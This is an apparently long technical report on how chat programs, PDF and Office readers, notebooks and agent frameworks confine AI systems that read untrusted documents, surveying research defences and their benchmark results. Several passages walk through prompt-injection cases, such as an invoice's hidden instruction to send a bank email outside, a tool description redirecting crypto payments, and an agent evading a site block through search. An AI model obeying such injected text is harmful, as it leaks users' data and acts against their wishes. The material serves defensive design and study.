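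### A display-only invoice

A server that only displays the invoice can declare very little. The example below omits the tool's description and input format, and the viewer's HTML. The server sends the two parts separately, so the labels "tool" and "viewer" are only for the reader.

```json
{
  "tool": {
    "name": "show_invoice",
    "_meta": { "ui": {
      "resourceUri": "ui://invoices/viewer",
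      "visibility": ["model"]
    } }
  },
  "viewer": {
    "uri": "ui://invoices/viewer",
    "mimeType": "text/html;profile=mcp-app",
    "_meta": { "ui": {
      "csp": {
        "connectDomains": [],
        "resourceDomains": [],
        "frameDomains": [],
        "baseUriDomains": []
      },
      "permissions": {},
      "prefersBorder": true
    } }
  }
}
```

The `visibility` line makes the tool available only to the model. Every other tool on the server needs the same line, because by default the frame could use it too. The empty lists are strict but practical. nanoHUB's *MCP Apps (interactive ui:// resources)*, instructions from a scientific simulation site, uses the same four empty lists and an empty permissions field for interactive tools.

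Omitting the whole `csp` block would be slightly stricter in theory, because the chat program must then block scripts from making any connections, whereas the sample code from Salomon and colleagues lets the frame contact its own origin. Neither version allows connections to an outside server.

The server can also keep the supplier's words away from the model. A tool's result has a text part, which goes to the model, and a structured part, which goes to the interface and, according to Salomon and colleagues, stays out of the model's context. The server can put the invoice in the structured part and write only "Invoice displayed" in the text part. If the clerk later asks for a summary, the model can get the invoice's text then.

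The chat program has to supply the rest, because the specification has no field with which a server can turn off the frame's other requests. For a display-only document, the chat program should refuse:

- all tool calls from the frame;
- requests to read other material on the server, which might include other invoices;
- messages to the chat and background text for the model;
- requests to open links.

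It should also leave allow-forms out of the sandbox attribute. The CSP that Salomon and colleagues give doesn't restrict where a form can send its contents, so the sandbox has to block form submission.

Now suppose that a script hidden in the invoice does get into the viewer, and tries three things.

The script tries to load an image from the supplier's server. The browser blocks the request because the CSP allows only images that come from the frame's own origin or are packed into the page as data, so the supplier doesn't learn that the clerk has opened the invoice. The browser would also block a genuine logo unless the tool's server packed it into the page. If the developer had listed the supplier's address under `resourceDomains`, the browser would have sent the request, along with anything the script had written into the image's address.

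The script then sends a message calling the tool that approves invoices. The proxy passes it to the chat program, which finds that the server has reserved the tool for the model and rejects the call. If the developer had forgotten the `visibility` line, only the chat program's general refusal could stop the call. Without that refusal, the chat program could become a confused deputy and forward the call with the clerk's login.

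Finally, the script tries to read the conversation in the surrounding page. The browser blocks the attempt because the two origins differ. The script may still receive the clerk's language, time zone and device type, because chat programs usually send these to the viewer when it starts.

The browser blocks the image and the attempt to read the conversation, using checks that browser makers have had many years to test. Blocking the tool call depends on newer code in the chat program, where a mistake could let the call through even if the server's declaration was perfect.

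### The browser's own model and agent

Since Chrome 148, ordinary web pages have been able to use Gemini Nano, a language model that comes with Chrome and runs on the user's machine, according to Chrome for Developers' *The Prompt API* (2025, updated May 2026). A page sends the model text, images or audio and gets text back. By default, the top-level page in a tab and frames from the same origin can use the model. A frame from another origin can use it only if the embedding page adds `allow="language-model"`.

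The site's header can further restrict which sites may use the model. In an example from MDN's *Permissions-Policy*, part of a reference work for web developers, a company's header permits the model only for itself and one partner. The partner's frame also needs the `allow` attribute, which has no effect for sites the header doesn't permit. In a blocked frame, the browser reports the model as unavailable and rejects attempts to use it. According to MDN's *Prompt API*, the page must also use a secure connection, and the user must have interacted with it recently. Two browser vendors oppose the specification, so these rules may not spread beyond Chrome and related browsers.

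The default surprises people, which suggests that it works. In *Issues with CodePen demos*, Camden (2025) reported that code which ran on an ordinary page failed inside CodePen's frame because the `allow` attribute was missing. By October of that year, CodePen's list of allowed features included the model.

A frame with access to this model gains little power over the user's data. The model returns text to the frame, and the frame can act on that text only within its existing limits, as with the model packed into a PDF. The MCP Apps `permissions` field has no entry for the model, so a chat program that follows the specification wouldn't give the frame access to it.

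Offering tools to an agent is riskier. WebMCP is a proposed way for web pages to offer them, so that an agent can call a function such as "search orders" instead of working out which buttons to press. The Web Machine Learning Community Group's *WebMCP* is a draft and is not on the W3C's standards track. Chromium's *Intent to Experiment* lists a public trial in Chrome 149 to 156 and an estimated release in version 157. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Adds WebMCP Site Tools To ChatGPT’s Browser* reports that the browser in ChatGPT's desktop app already supports WebMCP, though tools in embedded content may be unavailable there.

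*Imperative API* (Klepper and Beaufort, 2026) gives Chrome's rules as of 16 October. A frame from another origin can't register tools unless the embedding page sets `allow="tools"`. A page can use a tool from another origin only if the tool lists the page's origin under `exposedTo` and the page names the tool's origin when it requests the list of tools. In a test that browser makers share, which Mozilla keeps in its source code, a frame loses the right to register tools after it moves to an origin that the policy doesn't cover.

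The `exposedTo` list protects tools from other websites, but it doesn't protect the browser's agent from a bad tool, since tools are registered in order to be offered to agents. The main barrier between a hostile frame and the agent is therefore `allow="tools"`. According to minutes from W3C (2026), when a working group agreed on this combination in April, one participant worried that an attacker might embed a site to confuse an agent, and another worried that agents would mix up tools from different frames.

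Tools can also have labels, such as "read-only", "untrustworthy output" or "irreversible". A browser can use the "irreversible" label to decide when to ask the user for confirmation. But the tool's author writes the labels, and a dishonest author can mark a payment as harmless. Chrome for Developers (2026) accepts in its security guidance that nobody can guarantee safety inside a language model, so the confirmation shouldn't depend on the model's judgement or the author's honesty.

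A page that displays an invoice in a frame should set neither `allow` attribute. Many people would be surprised that, by default, the supplier's page can do more in its own tab than in another company's frame. If the clerk opens the online invoice in its own tab, the supplier's page is at the top level. In a browser with both features, it can then offer tools to the agent and, after a click, use the built-in model. Inside the frame it can do neither by default. A company can close part of this gap with an administrator's setting, described in Chromium's *Intent to Ship*, that blocks web pages from using the built-in model.

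### Misleading content inside the frame

These controls limit what a frame can reach, but the frame can still display anything within its borders. It could show a false notice that the supplier has changed banks, or a copy of the chat program's login window. Salomon and colleagues acknowledge that an interface can display misleading content, and recommend that chat programs clearly mark the frame's boundary.

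Some design features make it harder to see where an embedded interface ends and the chat program begins. The server can request a frame without a visible border or background. The chat program can send the interface its colours and fonts so that the interface matches its surroundings, but this also makes an imitation of the chat program's own window more convincing. An interface can also request to fill the whole window, though the chat program can decline. These features make legitimate interfaces look better, but a display-only document needs none of them. For such a document, the chat program should draw the border itself, whatever the server requests, and keep the document inside the conversation.

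The chat program should also put its real approval prompts outside the frame, where the document can't draw. A false login window would be less dangerous under the display-only settings, because the frame would have trouble sending a stolen password anywhere. Those settings wouldn't stop the notice about new bank details, which needs no connection. A clear border lets the clerk see that the notice belongs to the invoice and not to the chat program, but it doesn't show whether the account number is right.

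## How PDF readers, office programs and notebooks confine documents

The clerk will often open an invoice outside a chat program, as a PDF attachment or a spreadsheet. A colleague who analyses spending might receive a notebook, a file that mixes text with code. Hostile documents were a problem for the programs that open these files long before the programs had assistants, and each program limits what a file may do until the user trusts it. But the assistant usually runs in the program around the file or on the vendor's servers, so most of these limits don't apply to it.

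### Scripts in a PDF

A PDF can contain JavaScript, usually to add up the figures in a form or check that a date is valid. Chrome, Edge and Firefox run it. People regularly report this to browser makers as a security flaw, and the makers close the reports as "By Design", according to *Browser Security Bugs that Aren’t*, a text/plain post by Eric Lawrence, who works on Microsoft's security software.

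Lawrence explains that the script can do very little. Unlike a script in an ordinary web page, a script in a PDF can't read a site's cookies and stored data or send requests in the user's name, and it gets no special access to the website that the PDF came from. It can send the window to another address after the user has clicked or typed something, which Lawrence says is about the limit of its ability to make requests. This still gives the script a narrow way to send data out.

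A website that hosts suppliers' invoices as PDFs can't use a Content Security Policy to stop scripts in them from running in Chrome or Edge. Both browsers use Chromium's code, which ignores the policy for PDFs because the policy might block the web technology used to display them. Turning off JavaScript for the site stops the scripts in those browsers. Firefox has a separate setting for scripts in PDFs.

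Companies can also build a PDF viewer into their own product, and the limits then depend on how they set it up. Apryse's *Embedded JavaScript*, a guide to one such viewer, explains that scripts run by default, either after a click or automatically. The developer can make more available to the scripts or switch them off with one command. If an invoice is only for display, the developer should switch them off, since the total is already on the page.

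Adobe Acrobat offers scripts many more functions than a browser does. Any document's script can fill in fields, show messages and change how the page looks. Acrobat reserves riskier functions, such as saving a file to a chosen folder without asking, for what Adobe calls a privileged context. A script has these privileges if the user typed it into Acrobat's console, ran it as part of a batch job, or installed it in Acrobat's own scripts folder. A document's script can also get them if someone the user has trusted for this purpose signed the document.

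An installed script can also let ordinary documents use a privileged action. This is useful for a company's own forms, but a script that saves to any location the document specifies would be a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler. An invoice that the clerk has merely opened has none of these privileges unless an installed script or a flaw in Acrobat provides them.

### Acrobat's two sandboxes

Restricting the script functions doesn't help if a malformed image lets an attacker take over the program that draws it. Acrobat's defence against this is a sandbox called Protected Mode. According to Adobe's *Sandbox Protections*, Acrobat treats every PDF as potentially malicious and uses a process with few permissions for risky work such as reading the file, decoding images and running scripts. When that process needs something outside the sandbox, it must send a request to a second, trusted process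 called the broker, which checks the request against its rules and may also prompt the user.

In the user's own folders, the sandboxed process can normally read only the files that Acrobat needs to run and the PDFs that the user has opened. If malicious code in an invoice took over this process, it still couldn't read the contracts in the next folder. But the limit doesn't cover folders that every user of the machine can read, and an administrator's custom rules override Adobe's.

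Searching the disk from inside Acrobat also lifts the limit. Acrobat first warns that the search may need access to the user's drives. If the user agrees, the sandbox can read all of that person's files until Acrobat restarts. Adobe reasonably considers this better than having people turn Protected Mode off completely. Still, few users would guess that a search in the morning exposes their files to a PDF they open in the afternoon. Protected Mode also does little to stop data from leaving the computer. Adobe says that links in a PDF still work and that the PDF can still contact trusted websites.

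Protected View is stricter and nearly display-only. According to Adobe's *Protected View and Protected Mode overview*, it opens a PDF read-only and blocks scripts, form filling, printing and saving. A yellow bar displays a warning that the file came from a potentially unsafe location, and the restrictions end when the reader clicks "Enable All Features". In a browser, Protected View does not show this bar and lets people sign and save some forms.

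Adobe turns on Protected Mode by default in the free Acrobat Reader, but its documentation is inconsistent about the paid Acrobat Pro. The overview lists Protected Mode as off by default and implies that Protected View is on. Adobe's *Enable or disable protected view* lists Protected View as off by default in Acrobat, which is more likely to be right because Protected View works only when Protected Mode is on. Acrobat Pro users may therefore have neither sandbox unless someone has turned them on. An administrator can turn on both for the whole company and lock the settings.

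### Downloaded Office files

When a browser or mail program on Windows saves a file from the internet, it normally attaches a label called the Mark of the Web, which records where the file came from. Word, Excel and PowerPoint open files with this label in Protected View, a read-only sandbox in which macros don't run. The reader can leave Protected View by choosing Enable Editing, according to Microsoft's help for Word.

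Macros are programs stored inside Office files, and they can do almost anything the user can do. For years, Office let people turn them on with one click, so attackers wrote documents that told the reader to click. In 2022 Microsoft began blocking macros by default in files marked as coming from the internet, and removed the button for enabling them from the warning. To run them, a user must now remove the mark in the file's properties or use another route, such as a folder that Office already trusts. Enabling editing in Office therefore permits less than enabling all features in Acrobat, which also allows the PDF's scripts to run.

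Both protections depend on the mark, which can get lost. Some USB sticks use a format that can't store it, and some programs that unpack archives don't copy it to the files inside. Without the mark, Office may treat a stranger's spreadsheet like one made on the same computer.

The preview pane in Outlook or File Explorer displays a document as soon as the user selects it. Outlook doesn't run macros in a preview, but some program still has to parse the file, so an attacker may be able to exploit a parsing flaw before the user opens it. Adobe always applies Protected Mode to PDF previews in File Explorer, even if the user has turned it off in the main program. Since October 2025, Windows has also blocked File Explorer from previewing files marked as coming from the internet, because a previewed file could refer to an outside server and cause Windows to send it a scrambled form of the user's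 password.

### Notebooks

A notebook in Jupyter, a program popular with scientists and data analysts, contains text, blocks of code and the code's saved results. The code runs in a separate process called the kernel, usually with the user's permissions. Opening a notebook displays the saved results, which can include HTML and JavaScript, but doesn't run the code blocks.

Jupyter's interface is a web page. If a script in a notebook's untrusted results ran in that page, it could send requests to the Jupyter server in the user's name, including a request to run code in the kernel. Opening a notebook just to look at a chart could then run the author's code. To prevent this, Jupyter removes scripts and other active parts from HTML in untrusted results and doesn't run untrusted JavaScript at all.

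Jupyter decides whether to trust results by checking whether the current user produced them. When a user runs a notebook and saves it, Jupyter calculates a signature from the contents and a secret key on that user's machine. If the signature matches when the user next opens the notebook, nobody has changed it since. A notebook from someone else has no matching signature, so it starts untrusted. The user can trust the whole notebook with a command, or run the code to produce new results, which Jupyter trusts. Some interactive charts stay blank until then, but that is a minor inconvenience for being able to look at a stranger's notebook safely.

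An agent that can run code weakens this test. If the analyst asks an assistant to explain an untrusted notebook, a hidden instruction in the notebook could cause the assistant to run the first block. The notebook author's code would then run with the analyst's permissions, and if the assistant works through the analyst's session, Jupyter would probably treat the results as the analyst's own. An assistant that only explains notebooks shouldn't be able to run code or mark anything as trusted.

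### Whether the assistant works in protected modes

Acrobat's sandboxes don't remove hidden instructions from the document that its assistant sends to Adobe's servers. These instructions can reach the model before the user has decided to trust the file only if the assistant works in Acrobat's protected modes.

Acrobat's AI assistant almost certainly works in Protected Mode. Adobe offers the assistant in the desktop version of Reader, according to its *Frequently asked questions*, and Reader has Protected Mode on by default. Adobe's *Protected Mode troubleshooting* lists several features that fail in this mode, such as recording a sound comment, but the assistant isn't among them.

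Adobe doesn't document whether the assistant works in Protected View. Its January 2026 security overview of the assistant doesn't mention either sandbox. Adobe's *Generative AI technical requirements*, updated in May 2026, covers file size, page count, passwords and languages, but not Protected View. Adobe's troubleshooting page for people who can't find the assistant doesn't list Protected View as a cause. The yellow bar's statement that "most features have been disabled" suggests that the assistant doesn't work there, but Adobe should say whether it does. An administrator can check by opening a harmless file in Protected View and trying the button.

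According to Microsoft's compliance guidance for Copilot, the assistant can use the file open in an Office program wherever the file is stored, including on a USB stick. The guidance doesn't say whether this includes a file in Protected View. Neither the guidance nor Adobe's documentation for its assistant discusses the preview pane.

Disabling the assistant in Protected View could put users at more risk, because a clerk who wanted a summary would have to leave Protected View to get one, and in Acrobat that would also turn on the PDF's scripts. If the assistant stayed fully enabled, it could search the clerk's mail while reading a file that the host treats as unsafe. A better design would keep the assistant available in Protected View but let it read only the open file. Clicking Enable Editing would then change what the file could do without giving the assistant any more access.

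### Viewing and extracting as separate rights

Microsoft has one document permission that applies directly to the assistant. When a company encrypts a file or an email with Microsoft's rights management service, it can give each person specific usage rights. VIEW lets someone open and read the content, while EXTRACT, which Office usually displays as "Copy", lets them copy text out of it. For example, the recipient of an email marked Do Not Forward can read it but not copy, print or forward it.

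Copilot generally works on an encrypted document only if the user has both the VIEW and EXTRACT rights. This makes sense because a summary takes content out of the document, much as copying does. Suppose a finance director sends a clerk an encrypted budget with VIEW but not EXTRACT. The clerk can read it in Excel but can't use Copilot on it. If the clerk later asks Copilot about budgets, it may offer a link to the file but won't summarise it.

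The two rights don't cover every case. Microsoft and its more detailed guidance describe these differences:

| Content | What Copilot can do |
|---|---|
| Encrypted file, user has VIEW and EXTRACT | Usually read and summarise it |
| Encrypted file, user has only VIEW | Link to it, but not summarise it |
| Encrypted page in the active tab of the Edge browser, user has only VIEW | Use the content, unless the company applies data loss prevention in Edge |
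| File with a password | Use it only while the user has it open in the same program |
| Email encrypted with S/MIME, an older standard | Nothing, even while the email is open |
| File with Double Key Encryption, Microsoft's option for the most sensitive data | Nothing, even while the file is open |

The Edge exception matters because people often read Office documents in a browser. Copilot could be blocked from reading a budget in desktop Excel but able to read the same budget in a browser tab. Copilot Chat, the assistant's general chat window, also has an exception. If someone restricts a file separately from its sensitivity label (a tag such as "General" or "Confidential"), Copilot Chat may return the file's content even though the user lacks EXTRACT.

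In Teams, Microsoft's Channel Agent checks the access rights of the person who asks a question but not those of everyone else in the channel, so its answer can show colleagues the contents of a file they can't open. Microsoft warns the person who asks that this can happen, and an administrator can turn the agent off.

To keep the assistant out, whoever sets up the encryption also has to leave out the EXTRACT permission. The Editor level, Microsoft's default when an administrator sets permissions for a label, includes it. So does Outlook's Encrypt-Only option, although someone choosing it might reasonably expect it to block the assistant. Acrobat has a similar but simpler restriction, since its assistant doesn't support PDFs with a password or a "do not copy" setting.

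These rights don't protect the reader from the author, because a supplier who hides an instruction in an invoice will send the file without encryption.

EXTRACT also can't keep Copilot away from something the user encrypted, because the person who applies the encryption always holds every right. If the finance director encrypts a confidential email, the director's own Copilot is still allowed to read it. To prevent that, the company needs a separate data loss prevention (DLP) policy. An administrator lists sensitivity labels in the policy, and Copilot is then supposed to leave emails and files with those labels out of its summaries.

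### Confidential mail in Sent Items and Drafts

This control failed in early 2026, when Copilot Chat summarised confidential emails in Sent Items and Drafts. According to Office 365 IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026), customers first reported the problem on 21 January. Microsoft issued service advisory CW1226324 on 3 February and gave the cause as a "code issue" that let Copilot pick up items from those folders. Other folders seemed to be unaffected.

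Few people noticed the advisory until BleepingComputer reported on it about two weeks later. The Stack, another technology news site, blames the mild description, in which Microsoft said only that Copilot was "improperly summarizing email messages". Customers had reported that Copilot was getting around their DLP policies. An administrator skimming a list of alerts could easily have missed that problem.

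Microsoft later told the BBC it had fixed the fault with a configuration update for business customers worldwide. In *Microsoft Error Sees Confidential Emails Exposed to AI Tool Copilot*, Turner quotes the company as saying that its "access controls and data protection policies remained intact", although Copilot hadn't behaved as intended. Microsoft also said the fault gave nobody access to information they weren't already authorised to see.

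A customer's account supports that last point. A notice about the fault appeared on an IT support dashboard at NHS England, part of Britain's health service. *Microsoft Copilot Chat exposes confidential emails of users* (Shrivastava, 2026) reports that NHS England told the BBC that only the authors could see any drafts or sent mail Copilot had processed, and that no patient data had been exposed.

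Microsoft's claim about data protection policies is harder to accept. The policies were meant to keep Copilot from processing these emails, and it processed them anyway, even if the settings may have stayed in place. Turner reports that Copilot could potentially read whole threads in the two folders, including messages the user had received from other people.

The fault put text that administrators believed they had excluded into the model's context, though it didn't send any mail outside the company. An attacker with a working prompt injection and a way to send data out could have tried to steal that text. Because the faulty code ran in Microsoft's service, customers didn't have to install a fix, but they couldn't repair it themselves either. Their settings would still have shown a policy that blocked Copilot, so the way to discover the failure was to ask Copilot about a confidential email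 and see whether it answered.

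## How the agent's tools and data flows are limited

A PDF reader can stop an invoice from running a script, but its assistant still reads the invoice's text and may follow an instruction hidden there. Controls on the agent itself limit which tools it can call, how long it can use them and where data may go, and they require a person's approval for certain actions. The best-documented controls are research prototypes, mostly for agents that write code or do tasks online. Summarising an invoice is simpler, so some of these controls' drawbacks don't apply.

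### Permission lists for tools

A chat program can restrict the frame that shows an invoice, but the tool behind the frame may have far more access. MCP servers, the programs that supply tools to agents, often run on the user's machine with all the user's permissions.

*AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) borrows a remedy from Android phones. Each server comes with a manifest, a short file that lists the kinds of access it needs, such as reading files or contacting the network. Someone has to make these generic entries specific when the server runs. "Read files" becomes a particular folder with read-only or read-write access, and "use the network" becomes an exact address. The user approves these choices in a dialog. AgentBound then runs the server in a container, an isolated environment that includes only the approved folder and blocks connections to any address the user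 hasn't approved. If the agent requests a kind of access that the manifest doesn't list, AgentBound stops the run.

A server that only reads invoices needs one entry, for reading files, and none for network access. The user can narrow the file entry to the folder that holds the invoice.

Someone has to write the manifests, and few developers have done so. Bühler and colleagues had a language model draft them from the source code of 296 popular servers. They report an accuracy of 80.9%, but that figure is based on few replies. They sent drafts to the developers of 96 servers, and 74% didn't respond. Of the rest, 17 accepted the draft, four rejected it and four were still discussing it. Two of the researchers also wrote manifests for 48 servers by hand, and the model's drafts matched 28 of them exactly. Most of the differences were permissions missing from the drafts, which would break a tool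 but wouldn't expose anyone's files.

To test the container, the researchers built a server that steals a login key. With the network blocked, the server could read the key but not send it. With file access restricted as well, it couldn't read the key. They also tested 14 malicious or vulnerable servers from public collections. AgentBound stopped attacks that needed a file, command or address outside the permitted list, but it failed outright against five of the servers. One was a time-zone tool whose description contained instructions for the model to redirect cryptocurrency transfers. The transfer went through a different server, which had permission to make transfers, so AgentBound allowed it.

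The container adds less than a millisecond to a typical operation and a few tenths of a second when a server starts, so speed is no reason to avoid it. The time-zone attack is a bigger concern for the clerk. A hijacked assistant with permission to edit supplier records could still enter a thief's account number without exceeding the permissions in the manifest.

### Fitting the tools to the task

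A manifest gives a server the same permissions whether the clerk wants a summary or a payment. In *Beyond Static Sandboxing*, Sidik and Rokach (2026) found the same problem in OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent. OpenClaw offers at least 15 tools in every session, including one that runs commands on the computer, although a summary typically uses only one. Their system, AgentWarden, sorts each session into one of six types based on the user's first message and offers only that type's tools. About 12% of sessions don't clearly fit a type, and AgentWarden gives these a small set of read-only tools.

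AgentWarden writes an AGENTS.md file that lists the model's tools. Sidik and Rokach argue that an agent can't misuse a tool it doesn't know exists. The file may prevent some pointless attempts, but it is only text in the model's context and can't block a tool call. A model can still guess a common tool's name or find it in the attacker's instructions. AgentWarden therefore also gives OpenClaw a list of tools to refuse, and checks every tool call in the model's reply before it runs. This check proved necessary in tests, where injected instructions led a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to try to run commands, which AgentWarden blocked.

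In a run of 500 tasks, AgentWarden blocked all 70 attempts to run a command and all eight attempts to start another agent session. It also blocked about 22 harmless file writes.

AgentWarden did much worse on AgentDojo, a standard benchmark that hides instructions in the emails, files and messages an agent reads. Of 949 attacks, 90.3% succeeded without AgentWarden and 88.9% with it. In the banking tasks, the rate stayed at 92.4%. Sidik and Rokach attribute this to the benchmark planting instructions in what tools return, while AgentWarden controls which tools the agent calls. That can't be the whole explanation, because an attack still has to call a tool to do any damage. More likely, the permitted set already contained the tool the attacker needed. For example, an agent that pays bills needs a payment tool, which an attacker who hijacks the agent can use to steal money.

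A summary doesn't have this problem if the agent has only the tools it needs to write it. AgentWarden's sample set for summaries has four tools, and the clerk's summary doesn't need three of them. Two of those three read the agent's memory. The third fetches web pages, and an injected instruction could use it to send data out.

Sidik and Rokach hoped that software could learn the right set of tools for each task by trial and error, so nobody would have to write rules. In testing, both trained versions ended up offering only one tool, a memory search, for every kind of task. AgentWarden now detects this and falls back on written rules, and the rule for a display-only document is one line long.

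### Permissions that expire

When the clerk adds the purchase order for comparison, the agent gets access to a second file. If the agent keeps that access after the comparison, an instruction hidden in the next invoice can get it to use that file.

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Lingering Authority*, presents a monitor called PORTICO that revokes such access. PORTICO works from a written contract for each task, which lists what the agent may use from the start, what it may request later, which event ends each grant, and what it may never do. When PORTICO grants a request, it issues a handle that covers one resource and one kind of use for a limited period. The handle is much like the key in Hardy's remedy for the confused compiler, except that it expires. Once the closing event occurs, PORTICO removes the handle from the agent's options and rejects any attempt to reuse it. A good reason isn't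 enough for the agent to regain access; PORTICO requires a new event from a trusted source, such as a person's approval.

In Santos-Grueiro's main example, a coding agent has to change one file and then a related one. PORTICO grants access to the related file on request and withdraws it when the tests pass. It refuses access to some packaging notes throughout, because the contract never mentions them. A contract for the clerk could allow the invoice from the start and the purchase order on request, and withdraw the grant when the agent has answered.

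Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a system that made the same grants but never withdrew them. Both completed the tasks equally well. After the grants had closed, PORTICO refused all ten attempts to reuse them, and the other system allowed all ten. Since withdrawal was the only difference, this mostly confirms that the code works as intended. It doesn't show how often agents misuse old permissions in practice. In a separate small test, which is more informative, blocked attempts rose from 67 to 84 when the agent could see every option, including those that PORTICO would block. Hiding forbidden options seems to reduce attempts, although the block itself provides the protection.

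PORTICO's guarantees are only as good as the contract, and writing one for every task is a lot of work. After a grant expires, the agent can't reopen the purchase order, but the text it has already read stays in the conversation until the host starts a new session.

Commercial products may not offer even a basic way to withdraw permission. For *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tried Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, in May and June 2026 and found no way within the app to revoke access to a folder. New sessions started without access, but old sessions regained it when the user reopened them.

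### Keeping instructions apart from data

Manifests, task-sized tool sets and expiring handles apply regardless of why the agent is using a tool. Information-flow control accounts for the reason by tracking where text came from. The host labels each piece of data, and the labels stay attached as the agent works with it.

Many of these systems build on the Dual LLM pattern, which Willison published in 2023. One model plans the work and calls the tools. A second model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted text so that the first never receives it. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) names CaMeL and FIDES as systems that use the pattern.

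CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, derives the agent's plan from the user's request alone. A document can supply data for a step in the plan, but it can't add a step. This is a strong defence against hidden instructions, but Michael and Roesner note that systems of this kind have difficulty adapting while they run, and that individual users can't adjust CaMeL's policies because they are part of its architecture. For example, an agent that has planned to match an invoice to a purchase order may be unable to continue if the file turns out to be a credit note.

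Microsoft's FIDES allows more flexibility. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give each piece of data a label with two parts. The first is T for trusted or U for untrusted, and the second is the set of people who may read the data. When the agent combines two pieces of data, FIDES combines their labels:

(i₁, R₁) ⊔ (i₂, R₂) = (i₁ ⊔ i₂, R₁ ∩ R₂)

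Here i is T or U, and the result is U unless both parts are T. R is the set of readers, and only people who may read both pieces may read the combination. FIDES can then apply two rules before each tool call:

- **Trust rule:** the agent may take an action with consequences, such as a payment, only if trusted text led to it.
- **Reader rule:** the agent may send data only to people in the data's set of readers.

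Suppose the clerk's assistant has more power than a display-only document justifies, and can search and send mail. The supplier's invoice contains a hidden instruction to find the latest email from the company's bank and send it to an outside address. The clerk asks for a summary. In the simplest version, one model both plans and reads:

| Step | What happens | Label on the model's context | Decision |
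|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The clerk asks for a summary | Trusted; anyone may read | None needed |
| 2 | The model calls the tool that reads the invoice | Trusted; anyone may read | Allowed |
| 3 | The invoice's text enters the context | Untrusted; finance staff and the supplier may read | None needed |
| 4 | The model follows the hidden instruction and searches the mail | Unchanged | Allowed, if the developer treats searches as harmless |
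| 5 | The bank's email enters the context | Untrusted; only the clerk may read | None needed |
| 6 | The model tries to send the email to the outside address | Unchanged | Refused |

FIDES refuses the request at step 6, before the sending tool runs. Either rule would block it, because untrusted text influenced the request and the outsider isn't in the set of readers. FIDES doesn't have to recognise the hidden line as an attack, so clever wording doesn't help the attacker. A cautious developer would apply the trust rule to mail searches too, and FIDES would then refuse at step 4. In Costa and colleagues' algorithm, a refusal ends the whole task, so the clerk would get no summary. That is annoying but much better than leaking the email.

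The simple version also blocks actions the clerk wants. Suppose the clerk asks the assistant to summarise the invoice and send the summary to a manager. The model has already read untrusted text when it tries to send the summary, so the trust rule blocks the message as it would block one sent for a thief.

FIDES avoids this by hiding the invoice from the planning model. It stores the text under a name such as `#invoice_0` and gives the planner only the name. The planner calls a separate model, which has no tools, to summarise `#invoice_0`. FIDES stores the summary as `#summary_0`, and the planner calls the sending tool with the manager's address and `#summary_0`. FIDES inserts the text only when the tool runs. The hidden instruction therefore reaches only a model that can't act on it. The choice of tool and the address both came from the clerk, so a developer can allow the message to be sent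 even though its contents are untrusted. The manager could still receive a false summary.

Some tasks depend on what the document says. If the clerk asks the agent to send a colleague a reminder only if the invoice is overdue, the planner has to learn from the untrusted text whether it is. FIDES can force the reading model to answer only yes or no. The supplier can then influence whether the reminder is sent but can't add an instruction, and a developer may decide that this is acceptable. Free text, such as an account number to pay, stays untrusted, so the agent can't use it in a payment.

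With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every injection attack in AgentDojo. When Costa and colleagues turned off the policy checks, some attacks succeeded, so hiding the text isn't enough without the policies. The extra machinery also reduced the number of completed tasks by 6.3% with the checks off. Under the same policies, FIDES completed on average 8% more tasks than the simple planner with OpenAI's GPT-4o and 16% more with the reasoning model o1. Microsoft ran these tests on its own system, using models that are now old.

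AgentWarden barely reduced attacks on the same benchmark. The two tests used different models and policies, so the size of the gap is inexact, but a gap makes sense because a shorter list of tools can't separate the user's requests from the attacker's once a task requires a powerful tool. Labels can separate them if the labels are correct. But FIDES treats the user's messages as trusted by default, so if the clerk copies a paragraph from the invoice into the chat box, the supplier's words become trusted too.

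FIDES also doesn't stop information from leaking through the agent's choice of actions. Someone who can see which tools the agent calls may infer something about the data. Costa and colleagues accept this leak because preventing it would mean forbidding almost any outward action after the agent had read something confidential.

These labels barely interfere with plain summaries, because the task ends with text on the clerk's screen, which FIDES doesn't treat as an action with consequences. The tasks the agent can no longer complete are those that require it to act on what it read.

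### Agents that use a web browser

Some suppliers publish invoices on a website instead of sending a file, and the clerk may use an agent that operates the browser. Its tools are clicking, typing and scrolling. A list of permitted tools does little to limit this agent, because a click can open an email or delete it, depending on what is on the screen.

Restricting where the agent may navigate is harder than it looks. In *ceLLMate*, Meng, Feng and colleagues (2025) describe blocking an agent from going directly to a particular site. The agent instead found the site through a search engine and clicked on the result.

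In December 2025, Google announced Agent Origin Sets, a control for Chrome's own agent. For each task, it divides the relevant sites into those the agent may only read and those where it may also click and type. For a summary, the supplier's website would be read-only and the company's bank would be in neither set. This suits display-only documents, but it helps less when a task needs write access, because a site where the agent may click could have both a "download" button and an "approve payment" button.

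ceLLMate can tell those buttons apart. Whatever the agent clicks, the browser normally has to send the website a request before anything changes there, and ceLLMate checks the requests. The website's developers publish an agent sitemap, a file that matches requests to actions such as "view cart" or "place order". They or another trusted party also write policies that allow an action, forbid it or set a condition, such as a maximum price. When the user gives the agent a task, a language model selects the policies that the task needs. It sees only the user's request and the policies' descriptions, so a hostile web page can't influence the choice. The user confirms the selection, and a browser extension enforces it.

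A condition that limits each order to $50 doesn't prevent an agent from placing two $49 orders, so ceLLMate can also count requests and allow only one.

Meng and colleagues report that ceLLMate blocked the prompt injection attacks in WASP, a benchmark for web agents, and increased response times by 7.25% to 15%. The best models selected the right policies more than 94% of the time, but the user must catch the remaining mistakes in the confirmation window.

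Sitemaps are the larger burden, because every website has to write one and update it when the site changes. Meng and colleagues wrote theirs by hand for 51 functions of GitLab, a site for programmers. If a sitemap is missing an action, the agent is no safer there than it is today. Meng and colleagues expect website owners to do the work because it protects their users, as Content Security Policy does, but this may be too optimistic for small suppliers. A company with its own invoice portal could start with a short policy that only lets agents view invoices.

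ceLLMate doesn't track where data came from. If an agent has permission to post comments on a site, an injected instruction could get it to post something private, and ceLLMate would see only a permitted comment. Preventing that requires labels like those in FIDES.

### Asking the user

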